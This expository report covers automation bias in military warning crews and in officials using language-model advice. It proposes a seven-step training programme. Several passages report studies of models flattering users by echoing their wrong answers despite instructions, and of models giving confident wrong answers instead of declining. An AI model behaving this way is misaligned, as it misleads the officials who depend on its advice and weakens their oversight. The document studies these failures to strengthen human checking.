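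Hawley knew the system for more than 35 years and had warned the Army about its automatic mode in 1992, so he is well informed but also has a stake in the matter. He gives no error rates from before and after the changes, so his account can't show how much the changes helped.

Interviews with 29 Patriot soldiers gave somewhat different results. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) asked the soldiers to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. Incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8, and automation bias ranked seventh, with 3.0. The low ranking may mean that the Army had largely dealt with automation bias. But the warrant officers who specialised in the system worried about it more than the others did, which suggests that soldiers may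 need to know a system well before they see how it could mislead them. The groups were too small to confirm either explanation.

The same interviews support Hawley's complaint about experience. The 15 operators had worked with Patriot for an average of 2.9 years, compared with 13 years for the eight trainers.

Crews had reported near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, and later tests had produced some of the same errors, so the Army had warning signs well before 2003. Nine of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in 2003 destroyed ballistic missiles, so a training officer who counted only successful interceptions would have judged the training a success. A better measure would have been how often a crew overruled the system in training. If a crew never did, either the scenarios contained no errors or the crew was not catching them.

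### Patriot and Aegis compared

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the Army managed Patriot with how the Navy managed Aegis. Both systems can identify tracks, recommend targets and fire without human input while a person supervises, but the two services gave people different instructions for using these functions.

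| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Official guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Preferred decisions by people, even with automatic functions available |
| Staffing and certification | Small crews; Hawley says training aimed too much at certifying them for duty | Several qualified officers and sailors help identify each track |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warned crews that equipment could fail and made them responsible for the result |
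| Notable failure | Crews accepted false classifications in 2003 | Vincennes's crew misreported correct data in 1988 |

The comparison shows that organisations can trust similar technology to different degrees, but it does not show that the Navy's approach is safer. Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and its single mistake killed far more people than Patriot's two. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that both approaches carry risks. They do not compare error rates, and the two systems had different missions, so doctrine can't account for all of the difference.

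They also write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. According to Crowe's more exact account, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgement. The system had recorded a climb and a civilian code, which should have made an F-14 attack less believable but did not rule one out.

Teaching crews to distrust equipment does not necessarily make them cautious about firing. A 1991 Navy training manual that the CSET researchers quote warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty. It then said that if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew could follow both instructions and still shoot down an airliner. Instructors therefore need to teach crews what to do when they distrust their data, as well as when to distrust it.

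### Hawaii, January 2018

Exercises can also cause a false alarm directly. In 2017, Hawaii's emergency management agency began preparing for a possible North Korean missile, which would leave residents perhaps 12 minutes to take shelter after a warning. Its officers practised sending a public alert quickly.

On the morning of 13 January 2018, the night-shift supervisor ran an unannounced drill during the shift change. He played a recorded message that imitated a call from the military's Pacific Command. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates emergency alerts, found that the message began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the phrase "this is not a drill", which was not in the standard script for the exercise.

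One warning officer said he heard the second phrase but not the first, and believed a missile was coming. The others on his shift understood it was a drill. At 8:07 he chose the live alert from a menu that also contained the test version, then clicked yes when prompted to confirm. People across the state received phone alerts telling them to seek immediate shelter from a ballistic missile.

The FCC blamed human error and inadequate safeguards. The day-shift supervisor knew about the drill but thought it was only for the night shift, so nobody properly supervised the officers who took part. One person could send an alert to the whole state without a colleague's agreement. The confirmation prompt had the same weakness as the second button press in Strategic Command's overseas rules.

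A separate state investigation reported that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and that colleagues had been concerned about his work for more than ten years. The agency dismissed him. He disputed the investigation's findings and maintained that he had acted correctly on what he heard. Whether or not the findings were right, a drill that includes contradictory messages about whether it is real will eventually mislead someone, and without a second check, that person's mistake becomes a public alert.

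His record, if accurate, was still the clearest warning sign in any of these cases. An officer who has twice mistaken a drill for a real event needs retraining away from live controls. The drill needs examining too, because others may have nearly made the same mistake unnoticed. A supervisor could find out by asking everyone after each exercise when they first knew it was an exercise.

The agency had also practised sending alerts but not correcting them. It took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had no message or procedure ready for a false alert. Officials had cancelled the alert within minutes, but this only kept it from being sent to more phones and did not notify anyone that it was false. A training officer could have found the gap by reading the drill checklist to the end and asking what the crew would do next if the alert was wrong.

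## How far officials trust computer and language-model advice

Warning crews and Patriot operators worked with computers that gave them tracks, counts and identifications. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce written answers, can give an official a page of assessment with reasons. It may summarise cables, assess a rival's intentions or recommend a response, but the official still makes the decision. Like a crew, the official can err by believing bad advice or ignoring good advice.

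### What defence and foreign ministries use

Most documented use of language models in these ministries is for office work. The US State Department introduced its own chatbot, StateChat, in 2024, and staff use it to draft, translate and summarise. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial language models to its roughly three million military and civilian staff.

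Armed forces also use AI to find targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data. Before 2026, 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Ukraine's Delta system pools battlefield sensor data, and Israel used the Gospel and Lavender systems to recommend targets in Gaza.

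In these real wartime cases, officers acted on computer advice. But the advice was mostly a location or a name on a list, so the cases are weak evidence of how an official would treat a written argument about whether a rival is bluffing.

The use of language models to advise on strategy is still mostly at the planning stage. In March 2025 the Pentagon announced Thunderforge, a project to use AI for planning and wargaming at its Pacific and European commands, but the announcement does not show whether commanders read or follow the advice. There is no public record of a language model advising a president or minister during a missile alert. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement leaves open whether AI may advise the people making it.

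In a crisis, language-model output is most likely to reach officials through ordinary staff work. An aide might ask a model to summarize 40 cables, edit the summary and send it to a minister, who may not know that a model wrote the first draft. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the appeal of this arrangement, in which people hand over technical detail and spend more time on larger choices. But an official may need that detail to notice an error in the summary.

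### Aircraft identification in nine countries

The largest experiment on trust in military AI advice tested members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to distinguish their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail.

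Participants first had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In each of the ten test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

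Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate depended on how much they had heard about AI, used it and knew about it. After allowing for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated the rate at 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The researchers concluded that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better balanced.

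These differences are fairly small, and changing an answer is a poor measure of bias because people should change a wrong answer when the advice is correct. It is more useful to know how often the changes corrected mistakes. When people who had done badly during practice changed an answer after an algorithm's advice, those with little AI background corrected a mistake only about half the time and otherwise replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those with the most AI background corrected a mistake nearly 70% of the time.

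Many participants also had good reason to take advice. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing between friend and enemy. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser, so some of the apparent automation bias was probably sensible.

Describing the algorithm as extensively tested made people only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers. They were most willing to follow a well-tested human analyst, but if the adviser was still in training, they preferred the algorithm.

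### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers counted automation bias whenever a participant changed an answer to follow incorrect advice from the algorithm. They counted the opposite error, algorithm aversion, whenever a participant failed to change an answer after correct advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

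| | Cadets | Similar members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| AI background, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change answer after correct advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

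The adjusted figures allow for differences in AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The true gap may be wider, because only people who start with the right answer can be talked out of it, and the cadets probably did so more often.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative, because they don't measure how often either group rejected good advice. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so a rate of 45% of all rounds means that people kept their answer in more than four-fifths of the rounds with correct advice. Most of them probably did so because their answer was already right.

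Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. The two groups took the test three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, which gave them more reason to trust their own judgment, although the difference in results remained after the researchers accounted for practice scores.

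Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence. But the researchers had decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so the description had no connection with accuracy. The cadets couldn't have known that, and had learned to respond to a claim about testing, which is sensible only if the claim is true. A ministry that buys an adviser on the supplier's assurances is in much the same position.

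Neither experiment used a language model. The advice was a single identification with no supporting argument, and participants always received it after making up their own minds. An official who reads a model's assessment first may never form an independent view to compare it with. The experiments also could not test errors of omission, such as overlooking a threat because the computer did not flag it.

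### What officers say about AI

Cadets seem enthusiastic but cautious about AI. In the West Point survey, cadets agreed that AI has many beneficial uses by a margin of 88 percentage points, compared with 73 among the public. But cadets were also more likely to call AI dangerous. The public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans by a margin of 27 percentage points, while cadets disagreed by a margin of 7.

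Other military surveys have found similarly mixed attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, who found that US cadets trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about how the military should use and oversee it. Lushenko also surveyed serving officers at US war colleges and found that their trust depended on what a system would do and who would oversee it.

Such surveys are weak evidence of what officers would do under pressure, because an officer who sincerely believes in checking AI advice can still fail to check it during a night shift. Students in Skitka's study often followed wrong instructions from a computer even though they knew it might fail.

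As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of how far officials trust language models, in which serving officials in a simulated crisis receive a model's advice, some of it wrong. In the closest work, from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play through a US–China crisis and had language models play the same game. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed in important details. Because the models replaced the players instead of advising them, the results do not show whether an expert would have noticed bad advice.

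### Why a model's reliability is hard to judge

A language model's wrong answers usually sound as fluent as its right ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this misleads readers.

Researchers can calculate the probability a language model assigned to its answer, called the model's internal confidence, which ordinary users don't see. In one study, researchers showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then checked both the people's estimates and the model's internal confidence against the correct answers.

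People who saw the models' normal explanations usually judged how likely an answer was to be right less accurately than the models' own internal confidence did, mainly because they gave high ratings to answers that were often wrong. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. Part of the gap arose because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a model doing better would naturally have rated it too highly.

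A second measurement, which is harder to dismiss, is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would give 50%.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 78% | 59% |

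The models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers were wrong, and very little of it reached the reader.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong. The models wrote versions ranging from a bare statement of about nine words to explanations with a median of 64 to 115 words. People scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the bare statements, too close to count as a difference. An official who asks a model for more detail may therefore become more confident without getting better at judging whether the answer is right.

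People gave lower ratings to answers that began with an admission of doubt. Their ratings became more accurate when the researchers selected answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Their own answers did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find better ones.

The participants were members of the public, and the models are now several generations old. Current models make fewer mistakes, and a specialist may spot an error that a layperson would miss. But crises tend to raise questions outside any one person's expertise. A specialist in Iranian politics, for example, is a layperson when asking about missile fuel.

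People also tend to judge a model as they would judge a person. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar, whom we might also expect to construct sentences well. This is a reasonable guess about a person, but a language model can answer a hard question and then fail an easier one on the same subject. An official who has seen a model write an excellent history of a border dispute may wrongly assume that it can also identify the army units there now.

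### How often different models guess

Trust in "AI" is too general to be useful, because models differ greatly in what they do when they don't have an answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent company, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and science. A model may decline to answer. The company's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

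**hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)**

The GPT-6.2 Astra figure below comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Claude Opus 5.5 figure comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model, autumn 2026 | Setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum effort | 59% |
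| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High effort | 4% |

The 59% rate applies only to questions that Astra failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those to which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part.

A buyer also needs to know how often the model is right to work out how often an answer is wrong. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, which is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus scored 48 and Carbon 54. Combining these scores with the hallucination rates gives the following estimates.

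| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Share of definite answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | About 1 in 5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | About 1 in 14 |

Opus gives more right answers, but a definite answer from Carbon is more likely to be right. The choice between them resembles the choice between crew A, which reported readily, and crew B, which was reluctant to report. Opus would suit an analyst who wants leads and will check each one, while Carbon would be safer for an official who has no time to check. An official who switched from Carbon to Opus and kept the same habits would accept about three times as many wrong answers per definite answer received.

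A model's rate can also change when its maker updates it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September 2026 that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra came two months later, but Artificial Analysis had removed some questions from the test in the meantime, so the model may not have become worse. An official who formed an opinion of OpenAI's models in the summer would have had to revise it by the autumn.

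Other figures called hallucination rates may measure something else. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. Rates of 2% and 51% for the same model are very unlikely to measure the same thing. To compare two such rates, a buyer needs to know what counts as an error in each and what the number of errors is divided by.

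Even a well-defined rate has limited use in a crisis, because the test covers only established facts, and an official may want to know whether a neighbouring army is about to attack. The figures show that trust in one model should not carry over to another, but they do not show how often any of the models would misjudge an opponent.

### Ignoring good advice

Doubting the computer can also be dangerous, a risk that warnings about automation bias can obscure. Kahn and colleagues give the example of USS Vincennes, whose crew would have done better to believe the data Aegis recorded.

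In a 2019 study, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make forecasts and then let them revise their answers after seeing advice. Members of the public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National-security professionals largely disregarded advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Assuming that an experienced person's forecast is better than a model's does more harm as models improve. Officials can check this assumption against the contests that the forecasting site Metaculus runs between AI programs and professional forecasters. Entrants build their programs specifically for forecasting, so a minister's general-purpose chatbot may do worse.

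How much weight an official should give a model's advice depends on how often each has been right. Suppose an official answers 70% of one kind of yes-or-no question correctly, a model answers 85% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the model will be right about 71% of the time, so an official who always overrules it loses most of the model's value. If the model is right only 60% of the time on another kind of question, the official will be right in about 61% of the disagreements and should usually overrule it.

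Few officials know either number. They are more likely to remember the one time the model made an embarrassing mistake, or the one time it was brilliant.

### How an official differs from a warning crew

An official reading a language model's summary is in some ways like a duty officer in Omaha in 1980 reading a display processed by NORAD's computer. Both depend on a machine that has already selected and interpreted the data, and because it is usually right, they are less inclined to check it. If three advisers have all read the same summary, their agreement counts as one source, as it did for officers looking at the same display. Asking a second model may add less than it seems to, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

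The comparison is weaker for false alarms. Misawa's operators had to guard against dismissing the rare alert that was real. Language models give good answers to most routine requests, so an official who uses one every day is more likely to stop checking its answers, as people did with reliable computers in the older experiments. A model that repeatedly warned of imminent war would be closer to the Misawa case, and officials would probably learn to ignore it.

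A crew's reports are also easier to score than advice to officials, because a supervisor can check whether a missile was launched and count the hits and false reports. Advice is harder to score because one page may contain accurate facts, a poor estimate of a rival's intentions and a reckless recommendation. The duty officer could check the direct sensor data, and an official can read the cables behind a summary, but no raw data can show for certain what a foreign leader will do next week.

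The most important difference is that crews often find out within minutes or hours what set off an alarm, while officials may wait much longer to learn whether a model's advice was right. Suppose a model advises that a rival is bluffing, the official stands firm, and no attack follows. The rival may have been bluffing, or it may have meant to attack and been deterred. The papers that would settle the question may stay secret for decades, so an official can use an adviser for years and have little except its fluency to judge it by.

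## Training officials to weigh a language model's advice

Officials seldom get feedback on a language model's advice in their ordinary work, so training has to provide it. The cheapest kind of training is a course on how language models work and where they fail.

### What courses on AI have achieved

A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

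Physicians given only sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Both groups received sound recommendations in three of the six cases, so if the errors did no harm in those cases, the loss in the other three was about twice that gap. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

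In a 2025 experiment, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru compared high-school students who had read a text about how ChatGPT works and fails with an untrained group. The text did not significantly reduce how often students accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers to maths puzzles, but it made them ignore more of its correct ones.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) trained 60 adults to deal with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Participants ranked items in survival scenarios, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then ranked the items again. Everyone watched a video about AI and sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the second learned to leave their own assumptions out and to ask for criticism and evidence. Neither group's final rankings improved significantly. The second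 group's training made the model less likely to copy a wrong item in the exact position the user gave it, but the wrong items still appeared in the model's advice.

A two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15 had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) had the pupils practise judging a model's answers and revising their questions. Two days later, pupils who had attended asked a follow-up question after a vague prompt 59% of the time, compared with 28% for pupils who had not. Their final answers were also modestly better. But the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

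Practice may explain the better result, as it did in the spacecraft experiment. A programme for officials should therefore keep the lecture short and spend most of its time on exercises and working habits.

### A programme in seven steps

Ministries already say that people will check what their models produce. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Rheault et al., 2026) calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in that field. The steps below make oversight a skill that officials can practise and instructors can measure. None of the studies cited for these steps tested senior officials in a crisis, and two of the steps rest on analogy alone.

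| Step | Warning-crew practice it copies | Evidence with language models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give officials the adviser's error rate for each type of question | Giving a crew the record of its own alarms | Indirect, from models that express doubt |
| 2. Have them record their own judgement first | Having each command post report its own sensors before anyone gives an opinion | Direct, with mixed results |
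| 3. Trace each key claim to a source outside the model | Comparing a display with the direct sensor feeds | Partial |
| 4. Treat a similar model's agreement as a weak check | Counting two displays fed by one computer as a single source | One study of expert quiz teams |
| 5. Run exercises with seeded errors and with surprising but correct advice | Seeding faults and real launches in drills | **Analogy alone** for the effect of training |
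| 6. Log advice and outcomes | Tracing the cause of every alarm | Direct for feedback, none for logs |
| 7. Retrain when the model changes | Retraining Patriot crews for new software | **Analogy alone** |

### Step 1: error rates by type of question

The ministry's staff can measure many of the error rates themselves by having the model summarise old cables and answer factual questions about foreign forces, then comparing its output with answers they already know. Officials should see a separate error rate for each task, along with how often the model declined to answer. The model's estimates of a rival's intentions are hard to score, so the record should list that error rate as unknown rather than use the rate from an easier task.

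The closest evidence comes from research on models that express doubt in their answers. Kim and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024). Most also saw answers from an AI system that was right half the time.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
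| AI answers without added doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half of the answers began with wording such as "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half began with wording such as "It's unclear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |

Only the first-person wording made a statistically clear difference, and people who saw it did about as well as they would have without the AI. The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the wording gave no clue about which were wrong. It seems to have helped by making people rely less on the system in general. A true error rate could help more, because officials could use it to see where to be careful.

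Knowing the model's accuracy rate could also make officials careless. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation on reviewing nuclear safety, Stein (2026) warns that an aid with 95% accuracy causes its worst failures after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Officials should therefore see examples of the errors alongside the rate, and be told how serious each error would have been.

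Another option is to have the model abstain on questions it tends to get wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that people who considered themselves experts in personal finance accepted more advice from an adviser that sometimes abstained, while others tended to accept less. Abstaining changed people's trust even though the advice was equally good either way. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) found that withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased missed cases, so officials need to know that the model's silence doesn't mean there is no threat.

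### Step 2: a judgement written down first

Someone who reads the model's assessment first may never form their own view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the advice only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking to request it.

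| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Three methods of making people think first more than tripled their success when the AI was wrong, but these people still did much worse than people with no AI. The methods did not differ significantly from one another. They didn't improve results overall, so people probably rejected more good advice as well. People who enjoy mental effort gained more from the methods. The designs that people liked and trusted least tended to protect them best, so officials who can switch such a safeguard off will probably do so.

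The results with language models give less support to forming a judgement before seeing the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 US physicians diagnose cases with a customised GPT-4. Those who consulted it first scored 85%, those who gave their own diagnosis first scored 82%, and physicians without it scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups was not significant overall, though physicians who saw the model's answer first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone did at least as well as any group, so deferring to it was usually sensible. Independent judgement matters most when the model is wrong, but the researchers did not deliberately add errors to its answers.

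They did find an unexpected problem. Physicians in the second group pasted their own diagnoses into the model along with the case. In a sample of those cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had not seen them. This happened even though the model had been instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view. Koyuturk and colleagues saw the same problem, in that people who started with worse rankings received worse advice. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models give more weight to an answer from a human expert than to one from another model, so a respected official may be especially exposed to this problem.

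Officials should write down their judgement before reading the model's advice, and keep it where the model cannot read it. The aide who questions the model should not know the official's view, or should at least leave it out of the prompt. After reading the advice, the official should write down any change in their judgement and the evidence that led to it.

Making a judgement before seeing a model's advice does not make people good at recognising bad advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions alone before showing them advice from GPT-4o. The researchers added a disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words or replaced the direct answer with a hint. These changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly because people used less advice overall, including good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better, and only on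 the logic questions. In some conditions, participants gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one, so an official's growing confidence does not prove that the method is working.

### Step 3: a source outside the model

Checking every sentence of a brief would take longer than reading the cables. The official should pick out the few claims the recommendation depends on and have someone find each one in an original cable, image or transcript.

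People seldom check a language model's answers for themselves unless prompted. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without the AI drew on their own internet search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who had the AI's answers. Showing sources seems to help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

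Officials can decide which claims to trace by asking what the recommendation assumes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first proposed a plan. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel harder. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, and asking both kinds brought no further benefit. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a ministry that chooses its training based on officials' ratings could easily pick the weaker method.

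Tracing can also give false comfort. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people reviewing the work of AI agents missed small but important errors. A better display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Specialist knowledge may not be enough to catch errors either. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that medical trainees detected a model's false statements with 55% accuracy, and 44% in complex cases.

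A claim can also match its source and still be false, because a rival may have planted the source. Rheault and colleagues describe a very small test in which experts judged fake cyber-threat reports genuine as often as real ones. The official should ask for a second source of a different kind for any claim that could lead to the use of force.

Tracing a summary's claims back to their sources doesn't reveal what the summary left out. If a model summarizes 40 cables and omits the one vital cable, an aide who reads five of the 40 at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. The aide should instead start with the cables from the posts closest to the crisis.

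### Step 4: agreement between models

Officials will be tempted to ask a second model instead of tracing, because asking is quick. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments to study what happens when people consult two AI systems at once. Working in teams, 23 experienced quiz players gave an answer and then saw suggestions from two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores.

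Teams seldom missed a correct suggestion overall, but they missed 64.5% of them when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer. The strongest teams were particularly prone to this. When the humans and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence scores to choose between their answers was little better than chance.

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of a certain kind of question, and a second model agrees with 90% of its right answers. If the second model also repeats half of the first one's mistakes, an answer they agree on still has about a 6% chance of being wrong. If it repeats 5% of them, the chance falls to about 0.6%. A ministry can estimate how many mistakes the models share by giving both the same test questions.

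Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement, because it shows that at least one model is wrong and that someone should check the evidence. Officials can also ask the second model for the best evidence against the first one's conclusion, then trace that evidence as in step 3. Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

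### Step 5: seeded errors and surprising truths

In an exercise, officials receive a series of briefs and decide whether to act on each. An instructor has planted errors in some of them. The errors should vary, because practice with one kind of computer failure gave students little protection against another. One brief might give the wrong location for a brigade, another might omit a cable that contradicts its conclusion, and a third might present a guess about a leader's intentions as fact.

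The planted errors also have to be as well written as the rest of the brief. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a children's course in which software secretly rewrote a chatbot's replies when a child had set it up poorly. The replies kept their style and fluency but became materially wrong. A ministry could create faulty briefs in the same way and have a specialist check each one. The children's chatbots stopped producing planted errors once the set-up was good enough, but officials should also meet errors after asking a good question, because this happens in real use.

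Sound briefs with unexpected conclusions are just as important. An exercise might include a correct report that a rival is withdrawing troops when every adviser expects an attack. Without such cases, officials could score well by rejecting whatever surprises them, and would learn to dismiss the advice that could help them most.

No trial cited here tested whether these exercises improve officials' later decisions. The Pakistani trial used seeded errors to test physicians rather than to train them, though it shows that professionals can work through six cases in little more than an hour. The quiz teams' share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, but the researchers did not isolate the cause. It could have been better judgement of the AI or better teamwork.

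Instructors should use a separate network for false briefs about an attack, as they should for a crew's simulated attacks, because a well-written false brief would be even harder to recognise as false than a screen showing simulated missiles.

### Step 6: a log of advice and outcomes

Feedback strongly affects whether people learn which adviser to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

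| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people were no less likely to follow a model that had misled them four times in a row, but four conversations with feedback were enough to change their behaviour. Trust started high and fell when the model was wrong, rather than building up as it was right.

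A log could give officials some of this feedback. Each entry should record the question, the model's version, the advice, the official's earlier judgement and the decision. It should also include a prediction checkable on a set date, such as "the rival will move a second brigade to the border by Friday". Staff can score that prediction within days, even if they never learn what the rival's leader intended.

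Logs can also mislead. When an official rejects a recommendation, nobody sees what would have happened if they had accepted it. A short record proves little, since a model that was right 17 times out of 20 could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 62% to 97%. If superiors use the log to assign blame, officials will stop writing honest entries.

### Step 7: a new model

An update can change how often a model guesses, so before anyone relies on a new version, staff should test it with the same questions they used on the last one. The set has to be fairly large, because even with 100 questions of one type, a rise from five errors to ten could easily be chance.

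If the model's errors have changed, officials need new examples and a short exercise on the tasks that got worse. Telling them that the model has been "improved" would probably make them check its advice less. A briefing probably won't be enough, since even a full set of training events wasn't enough for the Patriot unit preparing to test new software.

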